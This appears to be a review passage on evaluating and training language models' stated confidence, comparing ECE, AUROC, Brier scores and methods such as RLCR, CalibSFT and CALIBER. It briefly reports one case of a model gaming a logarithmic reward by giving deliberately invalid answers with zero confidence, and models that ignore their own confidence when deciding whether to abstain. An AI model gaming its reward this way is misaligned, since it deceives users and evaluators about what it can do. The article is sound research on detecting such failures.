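In *reinforcement learning*, a model samples answers to training questions, and the training algorithm makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on correctness, nothing pushes the model's stated confidence towards its accuracy. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore subtract the squared confidence error from the reward, a method they call RLCR. With $y = 1$ for a correct answer, $y = 0$ for a wrong one, and confidence $c$,

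$$R = y - (c-y)^2.$$

A correct answer with confidence 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$q - \bigl[q(1-q) + (c-q)^2\bigr] = q^2 - (c-q)^2.$$

The best report is $c = q$, and the reward it earns, $q^2$, rises with $q$, so a worse answer never pays.

The RLCR reward, averaged over a question set, is accuracy minus the Brier score. In the running example, the reward is 0.490 for A, 0.550 for B and 0.496 for C. A's reward is 0.06 lower than B's, and this difference is exactly B's resolution. Reporting constant confidence is therefore best only for a model that can't tell which of its answers are more likely to be correct. If a model can tell but still reports nearly constant confidence after training, the cause must lie in the training process, because varying its confidence accordingly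 would earn a higher reward.

If a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared one, the best policy can be to report a useless constant confidence. An answer with a 0.344 chance of being correct then has an expected reward of about −0.30 even with ideal confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this to the logarithmic penalty being unbounded. Damani and colleagues tested both penalties on a toy prediction task that allowed an invalid answer. With the logarithmic penalty, the model gave the invalid answer with confidence 0 on nearly every task. Its ECE, Brier score and accuracy were all 0.00. The model had become a constant reporter with a base rate of zero, which the Brier score can't detect because no uncertainty about correctness remains.

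The squared penalty produced an accuracy of 34.4 per cent, an ECE of 0.02 and a Brier score of 0.22. Always reporting a confidence of 0.344 would have given a Brier score of 0.226, so the confidence here carried little information either. However, the toy task may have offered no way to tell good predictions from bad ones.

### Falling ECE and falling AUROC during training

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, blame the confidence that models report before this training begins. They sampled ten answers per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a mathematics training set. Each model reported confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5 per cent of its answers, and confidence was high even on wrong answers.

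They then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and two related methods. CoCA asks for confidence before the answer, and DCPO applies the correctness and calibration rewards to different parts of the response. Across the three training runs, ECE fell from 0.238–0.258 to 0.078–0.142, and AUROC fell from 0.708–0.735 to 0.641–0.680. Someone monitoring only ECE would have seen improvement while the model's confidence became worse at distinguishing its errors from its correct answers.

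Confidence also responded too little to difficulty. After RLCR, the model solved 90.8 per cent of the problems in MATH-500 and 51.8 per cent of those in the harder MinervaMath. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower on MinervaMath and mean confidence 9.7 per cent lower. The accuracy figure is clearly in percentage points, since the relative drop would be 43 per cent.

The 9.7 drop in mean confidence must also be in percentage points. Mean confidence on MinervaMath was about 74.8 per cent, so a relative drop of 9.7 per cent would mean it was 82.8 per cent on MATH-500, 8.0 points below accuracy. That is impossible because the reported ECE is 7.5 points, and ECE is never smaller than the gap between accuracy and mean confidence. A drop of 9.7 points puts mean confidence on MATH-500 at about 84.5 per cent. Confidence was therefore slightly too low on MATH-500, the easier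 set, and far too high on MinervaMath.

### Why rarely used confidence values change slowly

Reinforcement learning of this kind learns only from reports that the model actually samples. Suppose that, for a given answer, the model reports confidence value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$. Let $u_i$ be the expected reward for that value and $J$ the average reward over all values. Each value has a score $\eta_i$, called a logit, that determines its probability, and the gradient for that score is

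$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

The factor $\pi_i$ makes the update small for a value that the model rarely reports, however good that value is. Wang and colleagues prove that if one value has probability $1-\varepsilon$, the absolute gradients for all the values add up to at most $2\varepsilon$.

Suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being correct, and the model reports 0.9 with probability 0.98 and 0.3 with probability 0.02. Reporting 0.3 would score 0.36 higher on average than reporting 0.9, but the gradient towards 0.3 is only $0.02 \times 0.98 \times 0.36 = 0.007$. If the model used both values equally often, the gradient would be 0.090, about 13 times as large. Wang and colleagues sample eight responses per question. If each response had these probabilities, 85 per cent of the groups of eight would contain no report of 0.3.

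Training can still shift confidence from one common high value to another, for example from 0.95 to 0.85 on every question. This lowers ECE by bringing average confidence closer to accuracy, but it doesn't separate correct answers from wrong ones.

Under the bound, learning is slow but not permanently blocked. The bound also treats each answer separately, whereas updating a neural network on one question changes its reports on others. The best test of the explanation is to change the starting distribution and repeat the training.

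### CalibSFT: a broader range of confidence before training

Wang and colleagues' remedy, *CalibSFT*, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model learns to reproduce example responses. The model first answers each training question 50 times. The confidence target for each response is the average of the question's success rate and the response's own correctness, scored as 1 or 0. If 20 of the 50 responses are correct, the target is 0.7 for correct responses and 0.2 for wrong ones. These targets average $0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.40$, the success rate.

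The researchers then draw the same number of examples for each target value, so low confidence is as common in the data as high confidence. The model learns confidence from all the examples but learns reasoning and answers only from the correct ones.

They trained Qwen3-8B with five methods, each once from the original model and once after CalibSFT. Besides RLCR, CoCA and DCPO, they used ReDoubt, which trains confidence after accuracy, and C3RL, which uses whole numbers from 0 to 9. The tests covered eight sets of mathematics questions and eight of general reasoning and factual questions. Each cell below gives the average without CalibSFT, then with it.

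| Reinforcement learning | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 to 0.142 | 0.719 to 0.799 | 0.469 to 0.255 | 0.657 to 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 to 0.086 | 0.824 to 0.863 | 0.312 to 0.182 | 0.694 to 0.713 |
| ReDoubt | 0.169 to 0.143 | 0.811 to 0.870 | 0.240 to 0.189 | 0.699 to 0.739 |
| CoCA | 0.200 to 0.185 | 0.807 to 0.856 | 0.241 to 0.189 | 0.668 to 0.712 |
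| DCPO | 0.122 to 0.104 | 0.782 to 0.851 | 0.324 to 0.173 | 0.681 to 0.728 |
| C3RL | 0.281 to 0.144 | 0.684 to 0.797 | 0.480 to 0.174 | 0.622 to 0.630 |

CalibSFT improved average ECE and average AUROC for all five methods, so ECE alone would have supported the right overall conclusion. It would have been misleading in two narrower comparisons. Without reinforcement learning, CalibSFT nearly halved ECE on the general questions but lowered AUROC. Among the methods that started from the original model, DCPO had the lowest ECE on mathematics but a lower AUROC than RLCR, ReDoubt and CoCA.

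Results on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, are more extreme. DCPO from the original model had an ECE of only 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.593, close to the untrained model's 0.591. Its Brier score of 0.133 was barely better than the 0.138 it would have got by always reporting its overall accuracy. With CalibSFT, AUROC rose to 0.759 but ECE rose to 0.136, so anyone choosing by ECE would have rejected the version that ranks its answers much better. The Brier score also worsened to 0.165, because the confidence numbers were further from the accuracy they should have matched.

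The broader range of confidence may not have caused the gains. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model without balancing the targets, it put 92 per cent of its confidence reports on three values, compared with 47 per cent with balancing. But its AUROC was slightly higher, 0.817 against 0.799, and its Brier score was slightly better. They compared the models before reinforcement learning, so the results don't show which would have been the better starting point for it.

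Generating the 50 responses per question for CalibSFT took about 147 GPU-hours, more than the 127 for a full RLCR run, so longer RLCR training might have closed part of the gap. Random variation is a less likely explanation, since the gains for RLCR and DCPO persisted across three random seeds.

### RLCR on held-out questions

AUROC fell in RLCR's training curves, but its average on the held-out mathematics sets rose from 0.719 to 0.824 even without CalibSFT. One possible reason for the difference is that the training algorithm discards questions on which all eight responses are correct or all are wrong. If the curves cover only the remaining questions, they leave out many of the comparisons between easy and hard questions that raise AUROC on an ordinary test set.

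Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, also found that RLCR can improve both measures. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They then tested the models on held-out problems from the same collection, BigMathDigits, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Each cell gives the value before and after RLCR.

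| Model and test | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, eight mathematics sets | 0.344 to 0.145 | 0.719 to 0.824 |
| Qwen3-8B, MinervaMath alone | 0.477 to 0.231 | 0.608 to 0.616 |
| Cohere 7B, BigMathDigits | 0.208 to 0.092 | 0.644 to 0.753 |
| Cohere 30B, BigMathDigits | 0.137 to 0.029 | 0.609 to 0.807 |
| Cohere 30B, GPQA | 0.248 to 0.130 | 0.626 to 0.618 |

So RLCR does not generally leave a model with uninformative confidence. On MinervaMath and GPQA, however, ECE fell by about half while AUROC hardly changed. A reader who saw only ECE could not tell these two results from the ones in which ranking improved.

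### A near-constant reporter in the CALIBER experiments

Finlay and colleagues propose CALIBER, a method in which the model states its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. They train the first report to match the share of correct responses among several attempts at the question, and the second to match whether the particular answer is correct. The published scores use the second report.

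They compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods. One of these, CoCA-lite, reports confidence only before reasoning. These are the results for the 30-billion-parameter model on BigMathDigits:

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration training | 0.137 | 0.609 | 0.144 |
| CoCA-lite | 0.023 | 0.508 | 0.143 |
| CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.115 |

CoCA-lite and CALIBER both greatly improve ECE, to nearly the same value, but CoCA-lite ranks answers at about chance level, worse than the model did before training. Its accuracy was 82.8 per cent, so reporting a confidence of 0.828 for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.142, almost exactly CoCA-lite's score. Finlay and colleagues describe its behaviour as consistent with reporting nearly the same confidence every time.

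For each method, the researchers selected one of five checkpoints by its combined rank on ECE and AUROC, using the same test questions. This probably makes all the methods look somewhat better than they are, but it makes CoCA-lite's result more striking, because the selection favoured checkpoints with a higher AUROC.

A problem that Finlay and colleagues met while developing CALIBER suggests how this can happen. The training algorithm compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same question. Suppose half of the responses are correct and all of them state a confidence of 0.8 before reasoning. Each gets the same penalty, $(0.8-0.5)^2 = 0.09$, so subtracting the average leaves no signal for changing the confidence. The correctness reward still varies between responses and dominates the update. In their early runs, the confidence reports made before reasoning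 collapsed to a few values and never recovered. CALIBER avoids this by training only those reports at first, for 400 of the 500 steps on the smaller model and 100 on the larger.

Asking for confidence first does not always cause a collapse. CoCA-lite's AUROC was 0.681 with the 7-billion-parameter model, and Wang and colleagues' version of CoCA reached 0.807 on mathematics.

CALIBER's own results show the same pattern on one test. With the smaller model on GPQA, it removed most of the overconfidence, cutting ECE from 0.419 to 0.093, the lowest of the methods compared. But it did not make the errors easier to find, as AUROC only went from 0.584 to 0.585. The Brier score fell from 0.415 to 0.246, but always reporting the model's accuracy of 38.2 per cent as its confidence would have scored a slightly better 0.236.

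### Training data without examples of low confidence

Supervised training can teach a model to report nearly the same confidence for every answer if too few training examples have low confidence values. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that reflects how often its answers are right. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of correct answers to each question determined its target confidence, between 5 and 95 per cent. Cacioli preregistered the procedure, including a filter that kept only questions whose most common answer was correct.

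The filter removed most of the low-confidence examples. It kept 1,107 questions, and on 963 of them all ten answers were correct, so the target confidence was 95 per cent for at least 87 per cent of the questions. On 1,000 new questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2 to 49.6 per cent, and nearly all reported confidence stayed at the top of the scale. Cacioli did not compute ECE, but with confidence this high and accuracy near one half, it must have been roughly 0.4 or more, so ECE would also have revealed the failure in this case.

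Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. The new model used essentially two values:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |

AUROC was now 0.774. The ECE calculated from these figures is about 0.18, because both confidence values are too extreme. A constant confidence of 0.50 would have had an ECE near zero on the same answers, so selecting by ECE would have favored the constant, even though it doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

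To test whether the targets' content mattered, Cacioli trained another copy with the targets shuffled among the questions. Its AUROC was 0.501, so the gain did not come from practice with the format alone. Measuring a finished model can't provide this control.

The successful version is still an exploratory result from one model and one training run. Cacioli's paired estimate of the gain in AUROC is 0.168, smaller than the 0.220 difference between the two published values. Accuracy again fell, to 49.7 per cent, so the confidence scores before and after training apply to different sets of answers. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

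### Learning from labelled mistakes

*EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) also trains on wrong answers. In each of three rounds, the model attempts mathematics problems and an automatic check marks the solutions. The model then learns to reproduce the correct solutions and to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a solution is correct. Its reported confidence is the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

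| Model | ECE before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 to 0.871 | 0.525 to 0.573 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 to 0.108 | 0.555 to 0.568 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 to 0.415 | 0.544 to 0.595 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 to 0.297 | 0.408 to 0.637 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 to 0.137 | 0.676 to 0.835 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 to 0.131 | 0.727 to 0.797 |

AUROC rose for all six models, but ECE got worse for three. Both measures improved for the two models with eight billion parameters, so either would have supported the method. Qwen-3-1.7B was one of the three whose ECE got worse, even though its confidence became more useful. Before training, its confidence was higher on wrong answers than on right ones, and afterwards it helped tell them apart. Temperature scaling reduced the model's ECE after training to 0.079, so most of that calibration error came from the scale of its confidence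 scores.

Llama-3-3B had by far the largest improvement in ECE and the smallest in AUROC. It solved only 8.6 per cent of the problems, and much of the change in ECE came from lower confidence overall. Its Brier score after training was 0.097, still worse than the 0.078 it would have scored by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every problem.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, avoid changing the language model's own reports. During ordinary reinforcement learning for accuracy, they save the model's hidden activations and the correctness of each response. A separate small network, the *companion*, learns to predict correctness from those activations. For Qwen3-8B on five mathematics sets, this gave the following averages:

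| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Companion | 0.096 | 0.896 |
| RLCR | 0.105 | 0.857 |
| DCPO | 0.139 | 0.831 |

ECE and AUROC rank the three methods in the same order. However, the companion needs access to the model's activations and does not help a user who asks the model itself for a confidence estimate.

In one case from the same study, ECE fell without any calibration training. On MATH-500, the model's stated confidence averaged 0.995 before reinforcement learning for accuracy and 0.997 after it. ECE dropped from 0.196 to 0.059, while AUROC fell from 0.566 to 0.548. Higher accuracy explains part of the drop in ECE. The rest arose because Ni and colleagues computed ECE only on responses with a valid confidence value. An ECE of 0.059 implies that at least 93.8 per cent of those responses were correct, compared with 85.2 per cent of all responses.

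### Model size, subject matter and choice of comparison

The largest model in these experiments has 30 billion parameters, and most have eight billion or fewer. Many larger models already state informative confidence, so they may start training with more useful variation and be less likely to end up reporting nearly the same confidence for every answer. Except for Cacioli, everyone who trained on real questions used mathematics, where software can check the answers. Several of the tests in which ECE improved but ranking did not, including GPQA and DROP, covered other subjects, so results on mathematics may overstate how useful the confidence will be elsewhere.

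Most of the researchers were also testing methods they had designed against their own versions of rival methods, which can affect the results considerably. Ni and colleagues found that RLCR ended 9.9 percentage points less accurate than the model they trained only for accuracy. In the same comparison, Finlay and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter RLCR model lost 0.3 points, and Wang and colleagues' gained 1.2 points on mathematics. Researchers promoting a new method have a reason to look for weaknesses in older ones, so CoCA-lite's collapse is less convincing as evidence against CoCA. CALIBER's flat AUROC on GPQA and the failure of Cacioli's registered procedure are stronger evidence in this respect, because they count against the researchers' own methods.

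## What uninformative confidence costs, and which measures to report together

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and abstaining earns 0, as in the Qwen2.5 study. An answer with a chance $q$ of being correct earns $q - 2(1-q)$ points on average, so a user who trusts the reporter should accept answers with confidence above 2/3 and abstain on the rest.

In the running example, reporter A gives all 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.70, so the user accepts every answer and earns $700 - 600 = 100$ points. With reporter B, the user accepts only group H and earns $540 - 120 = 420$. Reporter C's two values, 0.99 and 0.75, are both above 2/3, so the user again accepts every answer and earns 100.

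C's user can recover the missing 320 points by recalibrating, which turns C into B and raises the payoff to 420. Recalibration leaves A's reports unchanged, so A's payoff stays at 100.

The gap between the reporters depends on the penalty. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, the threshold is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

| Penalty | Threshold | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 550 | 550 | 550 |
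| 2 | 0.67 | 100 | 420 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | −660 |

When the penalty for an error is small, even the answers in group L are worth accepting, so identifying them makes no difference. At a penalty of 4, C does as well as B because the threshold falls between C's two confidence values. At a penalty of 20, C's user loses 660 points by accepting group H, where C's stated confidence is 0.99 but only 90 per cent of the answers are right.

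A's user never has a negative expected payoff, because following the threshold with any calibrated reporter is at least as good on average as accepting everything or accepting nothing. The harm from uninformative confidence is therefore missed gains, rather than the losses that overconfidence can cause.

The Brier score summarizes these payoffs over all thresholds. To compare penalties on one scale, divide each payoff by $1+\lambda$, so that at threshold $t$ a correct answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one costs $t$. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, an answer with confidence $c$ and correctness $y$ earns on average

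$$\int_0^c (y-t)\,dt = cy - \tfrac{1}{2}c^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[y - (c-y)^2\bigr].$$

Over a question set, this is half the difference between accuracy and the Brier score, or 0.245 for A, 0.275 for B and 0.248 for C. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) reviews the general result that proper scores are weighted averages of decision costs. The logarithmic score gives more weight to extreme thresholds, where C does badly, so it ranks C below A.

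### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration can reduce the reliability term but not the grouping loss. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 80 per cent of the time. All its errors come from confusing minutes with hours. Changing the confidence to 0.8 brings ECE to zero but lowers the squared error only from 0.17 to 0.16. The 0.16 remains even though anyone who could recognize the questions that cause this confusion could predict every error.

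Repairing a reporter like C requires only a small set of labelled answers. With 50 labelled answers from L, the observed accuracy would typically be within about 0.07 of the true 0.40. That is far enough below 2/3 to show that the user should reject the group. The labelled answers should resemble those the user will face later.

When no such labels exist, Dey and colleagues train a probe on other questions to predict whether an answer is correct, then fit an order-preserving recalibration function to the probe's predictions on the new questions. This works if the probe's errors average out at each confidence value. In their example, a probe that predicted 0.8 for every answer would produce the right correction but fail to detect the confusion of minutes with hours.

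Dey and colleagues also found that lower squared error does not always lead to better decisions about which answers to review. For example, at a penalty of 4, recalibrating C improves its Brier score but leaves its payoff at 300, because neither group crosses the threshold. A could improve only with a new source of information, such as agreement among samples or a probe that separates the two groups.

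### The dispute over the leading measure

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want calibration to be the main measure. They call AUROC "less interpretable and less useful for deployment" because it stays the same when a model inflates all its confidence reports equally. They are concerned about those who rely on the confidence value itself, such as a reader deciding whether to trust an answer or an agent deciding whether to act, ask or stop. They found no calibration results in the public reports they examined on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They propose reporting a calibration score beside every benchmark result, and they want reviewers to treat its absence as a methodological flaw.

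They concede that a model can push its ECE towards zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, and that the Brier score avoids this problem. But their proposal leaves the choice of score open, and if a leaderboard used ECE, a model that reported the same confidence every time could rank first.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, prioritise discrimination. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25 per cent error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5 per cent by abstaining meant discarding 52 per cent of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in the literature for realistic factual questions, the loss was about 28 per cent. It fell below 5 per cent only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

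The same calculation distinguishes A from B. Cutting B's error rate from 30 to 10 per cent means discarding 160 of its 700 correct answers, or 23 per cent. No confidence threshold can lower A's error rate without discarding all of A's answers.

Yona and colleagues would also give AUROC less prominence, because a single number doesn't show how many correct answers are lost at the error rate a user needs. They recommend plotting the share of correct answers kept against the error rate. By contrast, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a few samples is coarse. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found that the best-calibrated methods were not necessarily the best at identifying correct answers.

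Ferrer and Ramos argue that calibration measures should have no role in judging how good a set of probabilities is. They think adding a separate measure of accuracy or ranking doesn't solve the problem, because if one system has the lower calibration error and the other the lower error rate, the two numbers don't determine which to choose. A proper score does, and they divide it by the score of a constant base-rate forecast. For the Brier score, this ratio is one minus the skill score. For the logarithmic score, it is 1.00 for A, 0.76 for B and 1.08 for C, so C does worse than the constant forecast.

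They keep calibration as a diagnostic for developers. Their *calibration loss* is how much a proper score improves after recalibration, which is preferably fitted on separate data. In one simulation, an overconfident classifier on an easier task had a better Brier score than a perfectly calibrated classifier on a harder one. But the two tied on the logarithmic score, so choosing a proper score still requires deciding which thresholds matter.

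Much of this dispute arises because people use confidence differently. Someone who reads a single confidence number as a probability, and can't correct it, depends on calibration. A company that sends the least confident tenth of its answers to reviewers uses only the ranking of the answers, so it should look at the risk-coverage curve at 90 per cent coverage. A threshold derived from penalties requires confidence numbers that rank answers well and have suitable values. A proper score is the best single measure for comparing reporters before their use is known, provided they judge the same answers. If labelled data will be available, the comparison should also include scores after recalibration, since recalibration would remove a loss like C's.

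### Confidence in automated grading

Automated grading shows how these choices affect a practical task. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models whether students' answers met given grading criteria. They compared three measures of confidence: the model's stated confidence, the probability of the "yes" or "no" token, and agreement among five samples. The table shows averages over the four largest models (70 to 120 billion parameters). The column for constant confidence is calculated from the published accuracies.

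| Dataset | Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant | AUROC | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Stated | 0.150 | 0.209 | 0.191 | 0.612 | 3.8% |
| | Token probability | 0.250 | 0.252 | 0.190 | 0.644 | 0.0% |
| | Agreement | 0.218 | 0.228 | 0.185 | 0.563 | 0.0% |
| SciEntsBank | Stated | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.170 | 0.639 | 31.0% |
| | Token probability | 0.215 | 0.216 | 0.171 | 0.657 | 19.8% |
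| | Agreement | 0.198 | 0.204 | 0.170 | 0.550 | 0.4% |
| Beetle | Stated | 0.156 | 0.213 | 0.195 | 0.635 | 16.6% |
| | Token probability | 0.262 | 0.264 | 0.196 | 0.618 | 1.2% |
| | Agreement | 0.249 | 0.258 | 0.198 | 0.539 | 0.1% |

On all three datasets, agreement had a lower ECE than token probability but also a lower AUROC. Its confidence was nearly constant because all five samples agreed in 89.5 per cent of cases across the study, which gave those answers a confidence of 1. With so many answers tied at the highest confidence, users could accept almost none at a 10 per cent error limit.

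Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues recommend stated confidence because it had the lowest ECE throughout. The coverage results support that choice, but token probability had the better AUROC on two of the three datasets. Coverage at a strict error limit depends mainly on the most confident answers, while AUROC depends on the whole ranking.

Every Brier score in the table is worse than the constant's, as are the averages for the smaller models. The confidence could still have been useful. GPT-OSS-120B, the best-calibrated model, had skill scores between −0.02 and 0.03 for its stated confidence, but its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.69. It therefore resembles reporter C, and recalibration would probably have helped, but the researchers scored the raw values.

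The best model also depended on the error limit. With a 5 per cent limit on SciEntsBank, Llama-3.3-70B could grade 19.5 per cent of the answers automatically and GPT-OSS-120B only 11.5 per cent, although GPT-OSS-120B had the better ECE, Brier score and AUROC on that dataset. If the researchers chose the thresholds on the same answers, both coverage figures are somewhat too high.

### Models that do not act on their stated confidence

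In the payoff example, the user applies the threshold. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let ten models decide for themselves whether to answer. They told the models that a correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty was so high that answering was worthwhile only with more than 99 per cent confidence. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

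The researchers then applied the right threshold to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, this raised the average payoff of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. The averages, divided by $1+\lambda$, ranged from −0.86 to −0.52 before the change and from −0.46 to just below zero after it.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that stated confidence is often useful. The payoffs alone are weak support for this, because abstaining on every question would have earned zero, which is more than any of the ten models earned even with the threshold. A constant reporter that gave the models' low accuracy as its confidence would have led a user to abstain on every question.

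The ranking provides better evidence. Gemini 3 Flash's average confidence of 0.888 and ECE of 0.499 imply an accuracy of about 0.4. The area under its accuracy-rejection curve was 0.533, whereas a model that always reported the same confidence would have an area equal to its accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence was therefore informative, but the values were far too high for a strict threshold.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found a closer connection between confidence and action in Gemma 27B. When free to abstain, the model became more likely to abstain than to answer once its confidence fell below about 39 per cent. When given a threshold, it responded but underweighted its confidence, so a one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. Following a stated threshold may be easier than working one out from a penalty.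 *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses both kinds of instruction, including penalties of 1, 3 and 4, which imply thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.8. Where errors have serious consequences, using separate software to apply a threshold to recalibrated confidence is safer than relying on the model to abstain.

### A set of checks

Six checks cover the failures described so far. They require only the confidence reports, the correctness labels and a record of which question set each answer came from.

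1. *Score a base-rate constant with the same code.* This shows which measures cannot detect uninformative confidence. It also exposes faulty handling of ties, since the constant's AUROC should be exactly 0.50 and its AURC should equal the error rate. For a fair comparison of calibration, the constant should come from separate data.

2. *Plot a histogram of the reports, and count the missing ones.* A reliability diagram can hide the fact that nearly all answers have the same confidence. The count catches software that fills in a default value when it can't find a number.

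3. *Give the Brier skill score before and after recalibration.* A score near or below zero means that the raw numbers are no better than the constant, as in most of the grading results. If recalibration on separate data raises it clearly above zero, the confidence was informative but badly scaled. If it stays near zero, the confidence carried little information.

4. *Give AUROC with an interval and the number of errors.* AUROC catches confidence that doesn't rank correct answers above wrong ones, and the error count warns of a result that depends on a few answers. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) shows why the interval matters when predicting outcomes too. On 200 cases, GPT-5.5 had an AUROC of 0.851 with an interval of 0.80 to 0.90, which overlapped that of a simple word-frequency baseline at 0.831. Overlap alone doesn't prove that two methods are equal, so a comparison on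 the same answers should also give an interval for the difference. Answers from the same person or question should stay together in the bootstrap, as they did for each student in the grading study.

5. *Plot the risk-coverage curve and state how it breaks ties.* The curve catches errors among the most confident answers, which a good AUROC can hide. Stating the rule for ties prevents a constant reporter from benefiting from the order of the file. A line at the overall error rate shows what random selection would achieve.

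6. *Repeat the results for each question set.* This catches confidence that distinguishes easy sets from hard ones but ranks answers no better than chance within each set. It also catches overconfidence on one set that underconfidence on another cancels in the pooled ECE. If the system will choose among several answers to one question, AUROC within questions is needed as well.

### The three reporters on every measure

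The table collects the results for the running example, with ties broken at random where order matters.

| Measure | Better | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Lower | 0 | 0 | 0.194 |
| Reliability | Lower | 0 | 0 | 0.054 |
| Resolution | Higher | 0 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Grouping loss | Lower | 0.060 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | Lower | 0.210 | 0.150 | 0.204 |
| Brier skill score | Higher | 0 | 0.286 | 0.029 |
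| Logarithmic score, bits | Lower | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| AUROC | Higher | 0.50 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| Precision-recall area for errors | Higher | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| AURC | Lower | 0.300 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| Excess AURC | Lower | 0.250 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Normalized AURC | Lower | 1 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| AUGRC | Lower | 0.150 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Coverage at 10% error | Higher | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Payoff at a penalty of 2 | Higher | 100 | 420 | 100 |
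| Payoff after recalibration | Higher | 100 | 420 | 420 |

No single measure in the table shows both that A lacks information and that C needs different numbers, but ECE and AUROC together do.
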